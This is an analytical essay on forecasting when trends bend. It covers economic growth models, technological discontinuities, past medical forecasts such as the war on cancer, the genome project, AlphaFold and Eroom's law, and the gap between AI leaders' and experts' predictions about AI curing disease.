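A smooth curve can also result from two large changes that cancel out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that the number of researchers has been rising while their productivity has been falling sharply. Maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins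 fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), the team found that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews other evidence and finds a similar pattern in many fields.

If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, a downward bend is likely when the supply of researchers stops growing. With flat research effort, a growth rate of 2% would fall to 1% after 13 years. Falling productivity would also limit the upward bend AI could cause, if productivity falls because researchers use up the easier ideas and faster progress uses them up faster. Suppose AI raised research effort tenfold overnight, and effort then went back to doubling every 13 years. Progress would start at ten times its old rate, but the first decade would contain only about 39 years of progress at the old rate, and growth would drift back to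 where it started. The extra progress would never exceed about 43 years' worth. For a lasting bend, research effort would have to keep growing faster than before.

The record of the whole economy seems to support a much more dramatic forecast. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) estimated world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and found that it grew faster as it got larger. On his estimate, an economy ten times the size grows about 3.5 times as fast. If this pattern continued, output would become infinite around 2047 (the median estimate, with a 95% range of 16 years either way). Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, partly because real inventions take time to spread, but he takes the result to suggest that another economic explosion is possible, most plausibly through AI. When he included natural resources that growth uses up, a collapse followed the explosion.

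Growth since 1990 has been slower than his model implies. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that the same kind of curve fitted nearly two thousand years of world population history. It reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date they meant partly as a joke. The curve implied that the growth rate would keep rising, but the rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, eight years after they published, and has since fallen by half.

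The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) describes economic growth as a series of jumps instead of a smooth acceleration. It divides history into hunting, farming and industry, each growing at a steady rate more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years, then every 909 years, and would eventually double every 6.3 years. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every one to three weeks. His possible dates for that jump are 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120, depending on which past period he extrapolates from and how he measures its length.

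Hanson also refit his preferred model using only data up to 1900. The estimated doubling time for the industrial mode was 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data, but the date when industry would outweigh the older economy moved from 2020 to 2060. He concludes that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. This is the closest thing to a direct test of how well anyone can date a turning point, though it only compares one fit of the model with another. When he wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and it has not yet reached the 6-year rate.

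In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that the old data can support any of these patterns. He found very little evidence that growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. A one-time change fits the data at least as well, and would give much less reason to expect another. Some widely used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an old book. In the discussion, Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the year 1 are too uncertain to use, but replied that this mostly leaves people relying on their starting assumptions. He thinks steady acceleration is the simpler assumption because it needs fewer parameters than a series of jumps.

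In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. He adds that Hanson's episodes still point to another very large jump. The three views therefore differ much more about when the next turning point will come than about growth since 1800, for which the data are good.

### How often do trends jump?

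Another approach is to count how often technologies depart from their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 trends, including bridge lengths, ship sizes and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. Twenty trends had at least one jump worth more than ten years. Twelve of the 38 (32%) had one worth more than a century that clearly broke with a well-established trend.

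Ten events caused these largest jumps. Nuclear weapons produced about 7,000 years of progress in explosive energy per kilogram, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable produced about 2,000 years of progress in message speed. But penicillin didn't produce even a ten-year jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, and AlexNet, the program that set off the deep learning boom, didn't produce one in image recognition accuracy.

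The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and less formal count, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. In AI Impacts' data, the largest jumps happened about once per thousand years in each trend, on average. That would be a 1% chance per decade, but some trends cover very long periods with poor data, so the modern rate could be higher.

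Only some of these jumps led to a lasting change in the rate of progress. The output of books in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. The temperature record for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. But AI could produce a burst of new drug candidates without permanently speeding up medical progress.

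### Why accuracy rewards ignoring bends

Forecasters are usually most accurate when they assume the current trend will continue, because turning points are rare. But this strategy fails at turning points, when a forecast would be most useful because people can't prepare by assuming that next year will resemble the last.

Ordinary scoring adds to the difficulty because it gives forecasters little reward for narrowing down the date. Suppose a trend bends once in a hundred years. A forecaster who gives every year a 0% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.0100, where lower is better. A second forecaster identifies the right decade, which is extremely hard, and gives each of its years a 10% chance and every other year 0%. This improves the score only to 0.0090. A third forecaster who gives each year in that decade 30% and every other year 0% scores 0.0130, worse than the forecaster who gave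 no warning, although the 30% forecasts would have been far more useful to planners.

A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence about whether someone can date a turning point. People who keep predicting turning points and get them wrong deserve less trust, but a forecaster who has never predicted one may have lived through a period without any.

### Watching the causes

One way to date a turning point is to study what drives the curve rather than its shape. This approach would have suited world population in 1960, because population growth depends on how many children families choose to have, and a curve fitted to past totals leaves that out. Similarly, estimating when machines will be able to do a researcher's job requires studying the machines, because data on past economic growth doesn't contain that date.

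Adding a cause to a forecast does not always help, however. Costs usually fall as factories make more of a product, so a forecaster can predict them from production instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that in the vast majority of cases they erred in the same direction by similar amounts. This is probably because production usually grows at a steady rate, so it adds little information beyond the date. A cause is useful when its trend changes before the trend being forecast does, as the number of researchers might if governments cut research budgets.

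A causal model also requires a forecast of the cause. A model in which AI speeds up research depends on when AI becomes good enough to do so, and that date comes from extending a trend in AI's abilities, which could bend too. The AI Futures Project's model is causal, yet it assigned less than a 4% chance to the pace that METR reported in November. Even so, a causal model lets its users see which assumption failed.

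### Leading indicators

A new kind of growth usually begins in a small part of the economy. Hanson notes that scientific journals have doubled in number about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The whole economy was growing at roughly the same rate as the journals 200 years later.

Suppose part of the economy doubles every year while the rest grows at 3%. When the fast part makes up 1% of output, total output grows by 4.0%, 4.9%, 6.6%, 9.7% and 15% in the next five years. An economist watching only the total might be sure by the third year that something had changed. Seven years before that sequence began, the fast part was only 0.01% of output and added 0.01 percentage points to growth. Someone watching the right sector could have noticed the change about a decade before the economist.

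Choosing the right sector is hard. Many things double every year for a while, but Hanson writes that they almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. A forecaster who predicted a turning point from every fast-growing industry would nearly always be wrong. Hanson had two centuries of hindsight when he chose journals, and he calls the evidence weak. AI companies' revenue is an obvious indicator today because it has been growing several-fold a year, but it can't show where that growth will stop. An indicator is more convincing if there is also reason to expect it to keep growing, such as AI systems that can do more of the work of improving themselves.

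### Spreading the probability

A forecaster who can't date a bend can still give each possible date a probability. Suppose a curve that grows 2% a year has a 20% chance of bending to 10% in 2030, a 25% chance of doing so in 2045, and a 55% chance of not bending before 2050. Between 2026 and 2050, it would grow 7.3-fold, 2.3-fold or 1.6-fold, respectively. The median forecast is 1.6-fold, the same as if a bend were impossible. The average is 2.9-fold, and about half of that comes from the 2030 bend, so anyone deciding how much to prepare needs to see all the outcomes and their probabilities.

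Forecasters could base such probabilities initially on the length of the existing trend. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that 120 years of steady growth is not enough evidence to rule out a future increase. Laplace's rule, applied to those 120 years, gives about an 8% chance of a change in the next ten years. That figure uses no information about AI, so forecasters who have looked at AI should adjust it.

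The spread should then change as the years pass, and the formula for detecting a bend helps to decide how quickly. With noise of 2 points a year, an 8-point rise would show within a year. If the curve still looked normal in 2032, the forecaster should drop nearly all of the 20% chance of a bend in 2030. The chance of a bend in 2045 would rise from 25% to about 31%, and the chance of no bend from 55% to about 69%. But if the forecaster had predicted a 1-point rise in 2030, a normal-looking curve in 2032 would be almost no evidence against that forecast. A forecast of an enormous bend soon is therefore much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of a slight bend at some point.

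It is much harder to check whether the probabilities are accurate. Farmer and Lafond could check theirs for technology costs because they had thousands of forecasts from dozens of technologies, and the spread of the errors matched what their model predicted. For changes in the growth of the whole economy, there are only two earlier cases, farming and industry, and researchers still disagree about whether these were sudden or part of a steady acceleration.

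## How did past forecasts about biology and medicine turn out?

Some dated forecasts about biology and medicine can be checked against what happened. Forecasters usually expected too little of new research tools and too much of medical treatment. Life expectancy is an exception, because experts repeatedly predicted that it would stop rising and it continued to rise.

### Life expectancy and its ceilings

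In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, starting in 1840. The leading country changed many times, from Norway in the mid-nineteenth century to New Zealand (not counting Māori) by 1880 and later Japan. Life expectancy in individual countries sometimes seemed to level off, which they attribute to leaders falling behind and laggards catching up.

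Experts nevertheless kept predicting limits to life expectancy. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated how far death rates could fall with the knowledge of his time and concluded that life expectancy could not reach 65. Life expectancy for women in New Zealand was already higher. According to *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (Roser, 2020), life expectancy passed such limits within five years of publication, on average. Adding 2.5 years a decade to 65 from 1928 gives a forecast of about 83 for 2000, when life expectancy for Japanese women was almost 85.

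If life expectancy rose by 2.5 years a decade, it would take three centuries to go from 75 to the 150 that Amodei calls "on trend". Some demographers also doubt that it ever rose so steadily, because the early Norwegian death records were incomplete and the New Zealand figures described a small population of selected immigrants.

Several recent studies suggest that gains in life expectancy are slowing. *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950* (Cardona and Bishai, 2018) found that in countries where life expectancy was already above 71, the average gain per decade fell from 4.8 years in the 1950s to 2.4 years in the 2000s. This slowdown is weak evidence against the long trend, because 2.4 years a decade is almost exactly the trend's usual pace. The faster gains of the 1950s probably came from countries catching up.

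In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had slowed overall between 1990 and 2019. They concluded that fewer than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

These studies use period life expectancy, which is how long a newborn would live on average if this year's death rates never changed. A war or an epidemic can lower it for a while without changing the long-run trend. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead estimates how long people born in each year from 1939 to 2000 will live, in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 in the leading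 country would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods in the paper gave slower gains, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year.

To check whether its methods were too pessimistic, the team used five of them to forecast the life expectancy of people born between 1919 and 1938, which is already known. Some methods gave forecasts that were too low, one of them by 2.4 years on average. For the leading countries, this error was equal to 13% to 79% of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. The slowdown is therefore probably real but could be much smaller than in some of the forecasts.

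The best evidence for the slowdown in life expectancy gains is child mortality. More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller reductions in deaths before age five, which demographers have already counted and don't need to forecast. Rich countries have few of these deaths left to prevent. If 10% of children die young and doctors save all of them, each living another 75 years or so, life expectancy rises by 7.5 years. If only 0.3% die young, saving all of them adds less than three months.

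Gains among older people could in principle make up the difference, as they did after about 1950. After the earlier slowdown studies, Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher wrote in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity* that the record trend had continued up to the present. But Andrade and colleagues calculate that even if death rates fell twice as fast as they forecast, the gain for people born in Switzerland from 1939 to 2000 would average 0.32 years per birth year, compared with 0.52 before. Extrapolating linearly, death rates would have to fall three to four times as fast as forecast to restore the old pace. Medical progress for older people would therefore have to speed up greatly just to keep life expectancy rising as it did.

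Andrade and colleagues expect life expectancy to keep rising, so their forecast does not set a new ceiling. It relies on a known cause, whereas Dublin's forecast relied on the medicine of 1928.

### The war on cancer

*Mr. Nixon* (1969), a December advertisement in the *Washington Post* by the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, asked the president to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday, in 1976. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who believed that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. As evidence, the committee said that drugs could already cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and cause temporary remission in 17 others.

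Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971 and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Future's War on Cancer* (2011), hoped that people would look back on it as his administration's most significant action. The cancer death rate then rose for almost twenty years. According to *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010), the age-adjusted rate for men rose from 249 deaths per 100,000 in 1970 to 280 in 1990, then fell to 221 in 2006. The rate for women peaked in 1991 and fell by less.

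Changes in smoking were the main cause of both the rise and the fall. Men began giving up cigarettes in the 1950s, but their lung cancer death rate didn't start to fall until about 1990, and the rate among women didn't start to fall until 2002. Earlier diagnosis and better treatment also helped bring the overall rate down. A forecaster in 1970 would have had a much better chance of predicting the next twenty years by studying smoking than by studying chemotherapy.

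Farber was right about some of the cancers that drugs could already treat. By 2006 the death rate from Hodgkin lymphoma among men was less than a third of its 1970 level. But he was wrong to expect other cancers to follow quickly, much as Simon had expected the rest of AI to follow theorem-proving.

The failure didn't stop other organisations from setting ambitious dates. *The Promise of Comprehensive Cancer Control* (Friedman, 2009) describes a goal that the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, set in 1986. The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors, reports a similar goal from the American Cancer Society, a charity. Andrew von Eschenbach, the National Cancer Institute's director, announced a third in 2003.

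| Set in | Goal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Conquer cancer by 1976 | The death rate rose until about 1990 |
| 1986 | Halve the death rate by 2000 | Clearly out of reach by the mid-1990s |
| 1996 | Halve the death rate between 1990 and 2015 | It fell by 26% |
| 2003 | End suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | Hundreds of thousands of Americans still die of cancer every year |

Von Eschenbach's reasoning resembles some arguments about AI today. According to The Cancer Letter (2006), he told audiences that an explosion of knowledge and an "exponential" rate of progress would make the 2015 goal possible. Knowledge of cancer did grow very quickly, but the cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023 (American Cancer Society, 2026), or only about 1.3% a year. At that pace, it would reach half its 1991 level in about 2044.

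These dates were partly meant to motivate people, and the interviewer in *2015* (Miller, 2003) calls von Eschenbach's date a "challenge goal", so it would be unfair to score them as median forecasts. The committee also made a much better forecast in 1969, that 34 million Americans then alive would die of cancer unless researchers found new cures. Cancer killed 318,000 Americans in the year before the advertisement, and *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) projects 626,140 deaths for this year. If deaths rose steadily in between, about 27 million people have died so far, and many people alive in 1969 have yet to reach the ages when cancer is most common.

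Treatment has improved faster than the death rate suggests. Among patients whose cancer had already spread to distant parts of the body, 35% of those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021 survived for five years, compared with 17% in the mid-1990s. Better scans may account for some of the increase, because finding a tumour two years earlier adds two years to survival after diagnosis even if the patient dies on the same day. But earlier diagnosis is unlikely to explain a doubling in this group, so much of the gain probably comes from better drugs.

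### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading all three billion letters of human DNA by 2005, and it finished two years early. Forecasts of how doctors would use the result were less accurate.

*Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), by the project's American leader, described an imaginary patient in 2010. John is 23, smokes and has high cholesterol. He takes 15 genetic tests and learns a week later that he has 2.5 times the usual risk of heart disease, four times the risk of colon cancer and six times the risk of lung cancer. Drugs matched to his genes bring his risk of heart disease back to normal, and the news about lung cancer persuades him to stop smoking.

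In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) listed six predictions he had made around 2000 and judged that all had come true, with some caveats. But these predictions were much easier to fulfill than John's story. One was that predictive tests would exist for a dozen conditions. Another was that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal, which was hardly in doubt. Collins also conceded that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

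The cost of sequencing DNA fell about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, halving roughly every nine months. If it had halved every two years, like the cost of computing under Moore's law, it would have fallen only 32-fold. *Managing risks in drug discovery* compares the first genome, which took more than ten years and $3 billion, with later ones that took a few days and $1,000. This exaggerates the gain because the $3 billion also paid for maps, technology and the genomes of other species. The search for the cystic fibrosis gene shows the change more clearly. Francis Collins and others found the gene in 1989 after spending years and about $50 million, and by 2010 he thought a good graduate student could have done it in a few days.

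The medicine lagged because common diseases turned out to be more complicated than John's story assumed, with each of his risks coming from one to three genes. When researchers compared the DNA of many thousands of people, they found many variants that each changed the risk only slightly. By 2010, these variants explained only a small part of why common diseases run in families. Collins also put the number of genes at about 80,000, but it is closer to 20,000.

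Collins expected useful risk tests to come first and new drugs to take many more years, but to some extent the reverse happened. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the product of a single faulty gene in one kind of leukaemia, was in use by 2001, but in 2010 Collins still described predictions of common diseases as "quite limited".

In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian also thought it likely that by 2020 doctors would take a molecular fingerprint of every tumour and match the treatment to it. Doctors now do this for many advanced cancers, though not for every tumour. They can also order a set of tests like John's for far less than it would have cost in 1999, but few healthy 23-year-olds take one. The most useful advice for John at an ordinary clinic today would still be to lower his cholesterol and stop smoking.

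### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have tried since the 1970s to calculate it from the order of the molecules in the chain. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published, and the entrants try to predict those shapes. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of the chain that an entrant puts close to the right place.

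From 2006 to 2016, the best entrant's typical score on the hardest proteins, those unlike any with a known shape, stayed between about 30 and 40. In 2018 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, scored almost 60. In 2020 its successor scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall, which is about the accuracy of many laboratory measurements.

People in the field seem to have been very surprised. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said in DeepMind's own announcement that the advance had come decades before many of them would have predicted. Nobody seems to have surveyed the field before 2018, so the size of the error is uncertain. A forecaster who assumed in 2016 that scores would stay at 40 would have been 47 points too low for 2020. One who assumed in 2018 that the new rate of improvement would continue would have predicted about 78, which was about 9 points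 too low. But one unusual contest was very little evidence that the rate had changed permanently.

Protein structure prediction was unusually well suited to AI. Laboratories had spent about fifty years building a public collection of well over 100,000 measured protein shapes, which AlphaFold could learn from, and the contest provided a clear and fair test. Scannell argues in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that such data are missing for many poorly treated diseases because the laboratory models of these diseases are unreliable. An AI system trained on unreliable results will learn to predict those results, even when they don't match what happens in patients.

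Better knowledge of protein shapes hasn't solved drug discovery so far. Scannell points out that drug companies had used computers to study protein structure for decades while their research became less productive. AlphaFold may still make a difference, since the older programs were far less accurate. But a protein's shape mostly helps chemists design a molecule that binds to it, and a drug can bind well to a protein that turns out not to matter in the disease.

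### Eroom's law

In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named the declining productivity of drug research Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. Over the same period, many of the industry's tools became much cheaper and faster.

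In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth goes through the four causes Scannell proposed. New drugs have to compete with a growing stock of good old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies got used to solving problems by spending more money. And researchers overestimated how much it helps to test huge numbers of molecules against a single target.

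Scannell now puts more weight on the quality of the animals and cell cultures that companies use to choose drugs for human trials. About 90% of drug projects fail in people, though nearly all must have looked promising in the laboratory. Predictive validity is the correlation between how a laboratory model ranks possible drugs and how they would rank in patients. Scannell calculates that raising this correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many molecules. When a model is a poor guide to patients, testing more molecules mainly turns up more that work only in the model. Scannell used to run a consultancy on the validity of such models, so he has some interest in this conclusion, but it does explain how tools could improve enormously while results got worse.

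Whether Eroom's law has reversed depends on the measure. Scannell says in the interview that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been flat since 2010, but he describes a modest rise in his essay. Approvals have roughly doubled from the earlier 20 to 30 a year, but more of the new drugs are for rare diseases, so each has fewer potential patients. *The endless frontier?* analysed more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017 and found that failure rates had recently fallen at every stage of human trials.

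Even staying flat since 2010 is a large change from the earlier trend. If the number had kept halving every nine years, it would now be about 29% of its 2010 level, so a forecast that extrapolated the sixty-year trend in 2010 would have been too low by a factor of more than three. Optimists had also been wrong in 1997, when some of them announced, after rapid progress against AIDS, that drug research was returning to its golden age. The decline went on for another 13 years.

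The Human Genome Project probably contributed to the change. Scannell explains that modern genetics makes it easier to find patients who share a faulty gene and to build a good laboratory model of their disease. This works best for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Genetics has been much less useful for common diseases, the kind Collins's imaginary patient worried about.

### What the cases have in common

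Sequencing and protein prediction improved much faster than their past trends implied, while death rates and life expectancy changed by a percent or two a year at most. This is partly because a research tool does one thing, while a national death rate combines hundreds of causes. Hodgkin lymphoma accounted for 0.9 of the 280 cancer deaths per 100,000 American men in 1990, so a perfect cure would have lowered the cancer death rate by only 0.3%. Even several major successes in a row could be hard to see in the overall rate.

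The delays also differ. Biologists could use a cheaper sequencing machine as soon as they bought one, but when men gave up smoking in the 1950s, the effect on the lung cancer death rate came decades later.

Long-term trends in health and medicine have nevertheless changed. The American cancer death rate turned from rising to falling around 1990, and Eroom's law, the decline in new drugs approved per dollar of research spending, stopped holding around 2010. Neither change was the quick result of a laboratory breakthrough.

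Four cases and one law can't show that this will always happen. The cases are famous, American or mostly about rich countries, and people remember tools like sequencing and AlphaFold because they improved dramatically. Including laboratory tools that disappointed everyone would weaken the contrast. Only two of the cases involve a sudden improvement in a tool, and AlphaFold's is six years old, which is less time than most drugs take to reach patients. Even if half of all such breakthroughs led to large health gains within ten years, there would be a one-in-four chance that neither of two breakthroughs did.

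But medicine has sometimes advanced quickly. American deaths from AIDS fell by almost half in one year after combinations of drugs became available in 1996. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, and Scannell credits the mRNA vaccines with letting billions of people return to normal life. In both cases researchers knew which virus caused the disease and could measure within weeks or months whether a treatment was working. Researchers still lack both advantages with Alzheimer's disease and many advanced cancers, and AI would have to lead to effective treatments for these diseases to deliver decades of medical progress in a few years.

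## What do experts expect from AI in biology, and how fast could it go?

Several leaders of AI companies think AI could cure most diseases within about ten years. Drug company executives reject such dates, and panels of forecasters expect large gains in health, but over decades. The two sides disagree mostly about whether medicine lacks good ideas or lacks experiments, patients and time.

### Forecasts from company leaders

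Amodei has made three similar-sounding forecasts about different things. The one in his October 2024 essay is about the speed of research. He guessed that once powerful AI exists, research would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year.

In July 2026 Amodei told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*, he attributed this to the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around research. This doesn't contradict the essay, because its 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, which had not happened yet. A month earlier, he had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if progress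 continued for another year or two. It would then arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the 5 to 10 years would end between mid-2032 and mid-2038.

Late in the summer, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei posted on X that it would be possible to "cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* adds that he expected early signs of progress within months. In a November video for prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin's *Can AI cure cancer?* (2026) reports both the video and a reply from Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, who called such cures within ten years impossible.

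The forecast for investors is much stronger than the others, because a disease can't be a relic while people still die of it. The American cancer death rate would have to drop by 21% a year to fall by 90% in ten years, and it has dropped by only about 1.3% a year since 1991. American AIDS deaths fell by more than 21% a year in the late 1990s, but a single virus caused all of them. Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, which describes AI as "potentially curing" these diseases.

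Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been vaguer about dates. In a 2025 interview he said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI", and suggested that this might be possible in about a decade.

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told the Wall Street Journal that a technology leader had privately predicted AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years. Leiden called the prediction "complete BS". Vertex had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and none came up with a working drug. George Yancopoulos, chief scientific officer of Regeneron, doesn't expect AI to cut the time for developing a drug from 15 years to five.

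Both groups have a financial interest in what they say. Amodei was selling shares, and a drug company's expertise is worth more if drugs are hard to find. The executives know from experience how often promising drugs fail. But their experience with AI is limited to the tools of the past few years, so it is weak evidence about the much more capable AI in Amodei's forecast.

### Forecasts from panels

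Members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, disagree widely about AI's role in finding drugs. They forecast what share of sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI methods that became available after 2022. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the top quarter of experts said more than half, and the bottom quarter said less than 10%.

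Neither answer is a forecast of how fast medicine will improve. If every company used AI to find the same number of equally good drugs, the share would be close to 100% and patients would be no better off. The question also covers fewer years of discovery than it seems to, because drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through trials and approval. A drug approved in 2040 would probably have entered trials by about 2032.

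In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about health. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios, slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Measure | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
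| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts expect deaths from the three infectious diseases to fall by about 1.5% a year in the slow scenario and about 5.8% a year in the rapid one, which is nearly four times as fast but well short of tenfold. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years in the 77 years before 2023. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expect it to rise by 16 years in the following 77, a gain only about a quarter larger.

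The experts could still be expecting a lot of medical progress, because life expectancy is harder to raise now that few children die. Ending all cancer deaths would add only about three years to American life expectancy, since most of the people saved would die of something else within a decade or two. The ten-year gap between the two scenarios is therefore larger than the gain from ending cancer deaths, though far short of the doubling of lifespan in Amodei's essay.

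LEAP's rapid scenario is the one closest to what AI company leaders predict, so most of this disagreement isn't about how good AI will be in 2030. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would be the main way to reduce infectious disease deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. This is a good objection for malaria and tuberculosis, but it applies less to Alzheimer's, which rich countries can't cure either.

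Experts have underestimated AI in biology before. In another 2025 study, the institute asked biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but an AI model had already done it. They were wrong about what AI could already do, which they could have checked by testing it. Their error is a good reason to doubt late forecasts for AI's performance on written tests, but a weaker reason to doubt late forecasts for cures.

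Scientists who use AI are more hopeful than the panels. OpenAI asked 250 researchers to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 72% expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years, and 21.6% by seven to ten years. Finishing three years sooner means working about 1.4 times as fast, and seven years sooner about 3.3 times as fast. So roughly four in five expected less than a 3.3-fold speed-up, although all the respondents had applied for extra access to AI and were probably more enthusiastic about it than their colleagues.

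### What limits a very intelligent biologist

Amodei's forecast depends on how much biology would benefit from more intelligence. He compares this to an air force, where extra pilots help little once there are no planes left for them to fly. Four things in biology could run short in the same way.

Slow experiments are one limit on how fast AI could advance biology. Cells need days or weeks to grow, animal studies can take months, and studies of people often take years. Good data are also scarce, because most measurements are noisy and mix the effect a biologist wants to see with thousands of others. Living things are so complicated that it is hard to predict how changing one part of a cell's chemistry will affect the rest. Clinical trials also involve rules and paperwork, some of which Amodei considers unnecessary.

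Amodei thinks AI would find ways around these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces some animal experiments. His main evidence is major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, which he estimates drive more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many began as small projects that few people took seriously, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

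If most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, many AI systems could work on them at the same time, which is why Amodei thinks a tenfold increase is possible. If only the half of progress that comes from major discoveries sped up tenfold, overall progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast. Fifty years of progress would then take about nine years, consistent with the lower end of his forecast, but 100 years of progress would take about 18.

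The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, however. Researchers discovered in 2005 that the strange stretches of bacterial DNA matched viruses only because databases by then held the DNA of many viruses, data that even a genius would not have had in 1987. Hindsight also makes neglected ideas look better than they were, because people remember the ones that worked and forget others that seemed equally promising.

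Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments have to be done in sequence. Ten rounds of six-month mouse experiments, each depending on the last, would take five years no matter how many laboratories worked on them. But a thousand laboratories could investigate a thousand different questions in that time, so he thinks a very large amount of progress could fit into a short period, though not into a single year.

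### Is biology short of measurements?

Amodei's critics accept most of the limits he lists but give them more weight. According to Asimov Press, many of biology's bottlenecks are physical rather than computational. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it, even though it is the world's most studied microbe. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells, a step in almost every molecular biology experiment, can take up to a week. Human cells divide only about once a day.

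Transformer applies the argument to cancer. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and nobody has a dataset on it like the one AlphaFold learned from. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so a researcher studying how a tumour became resistant to a drug gets a single snapshot of some of its cells. Old laboratory records don't fill the gap, because they often omit details that now matter. Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company working on ageing, told the magazine that science will end up limited by its ability to "gather the most useful observations" as well as by cleverness.

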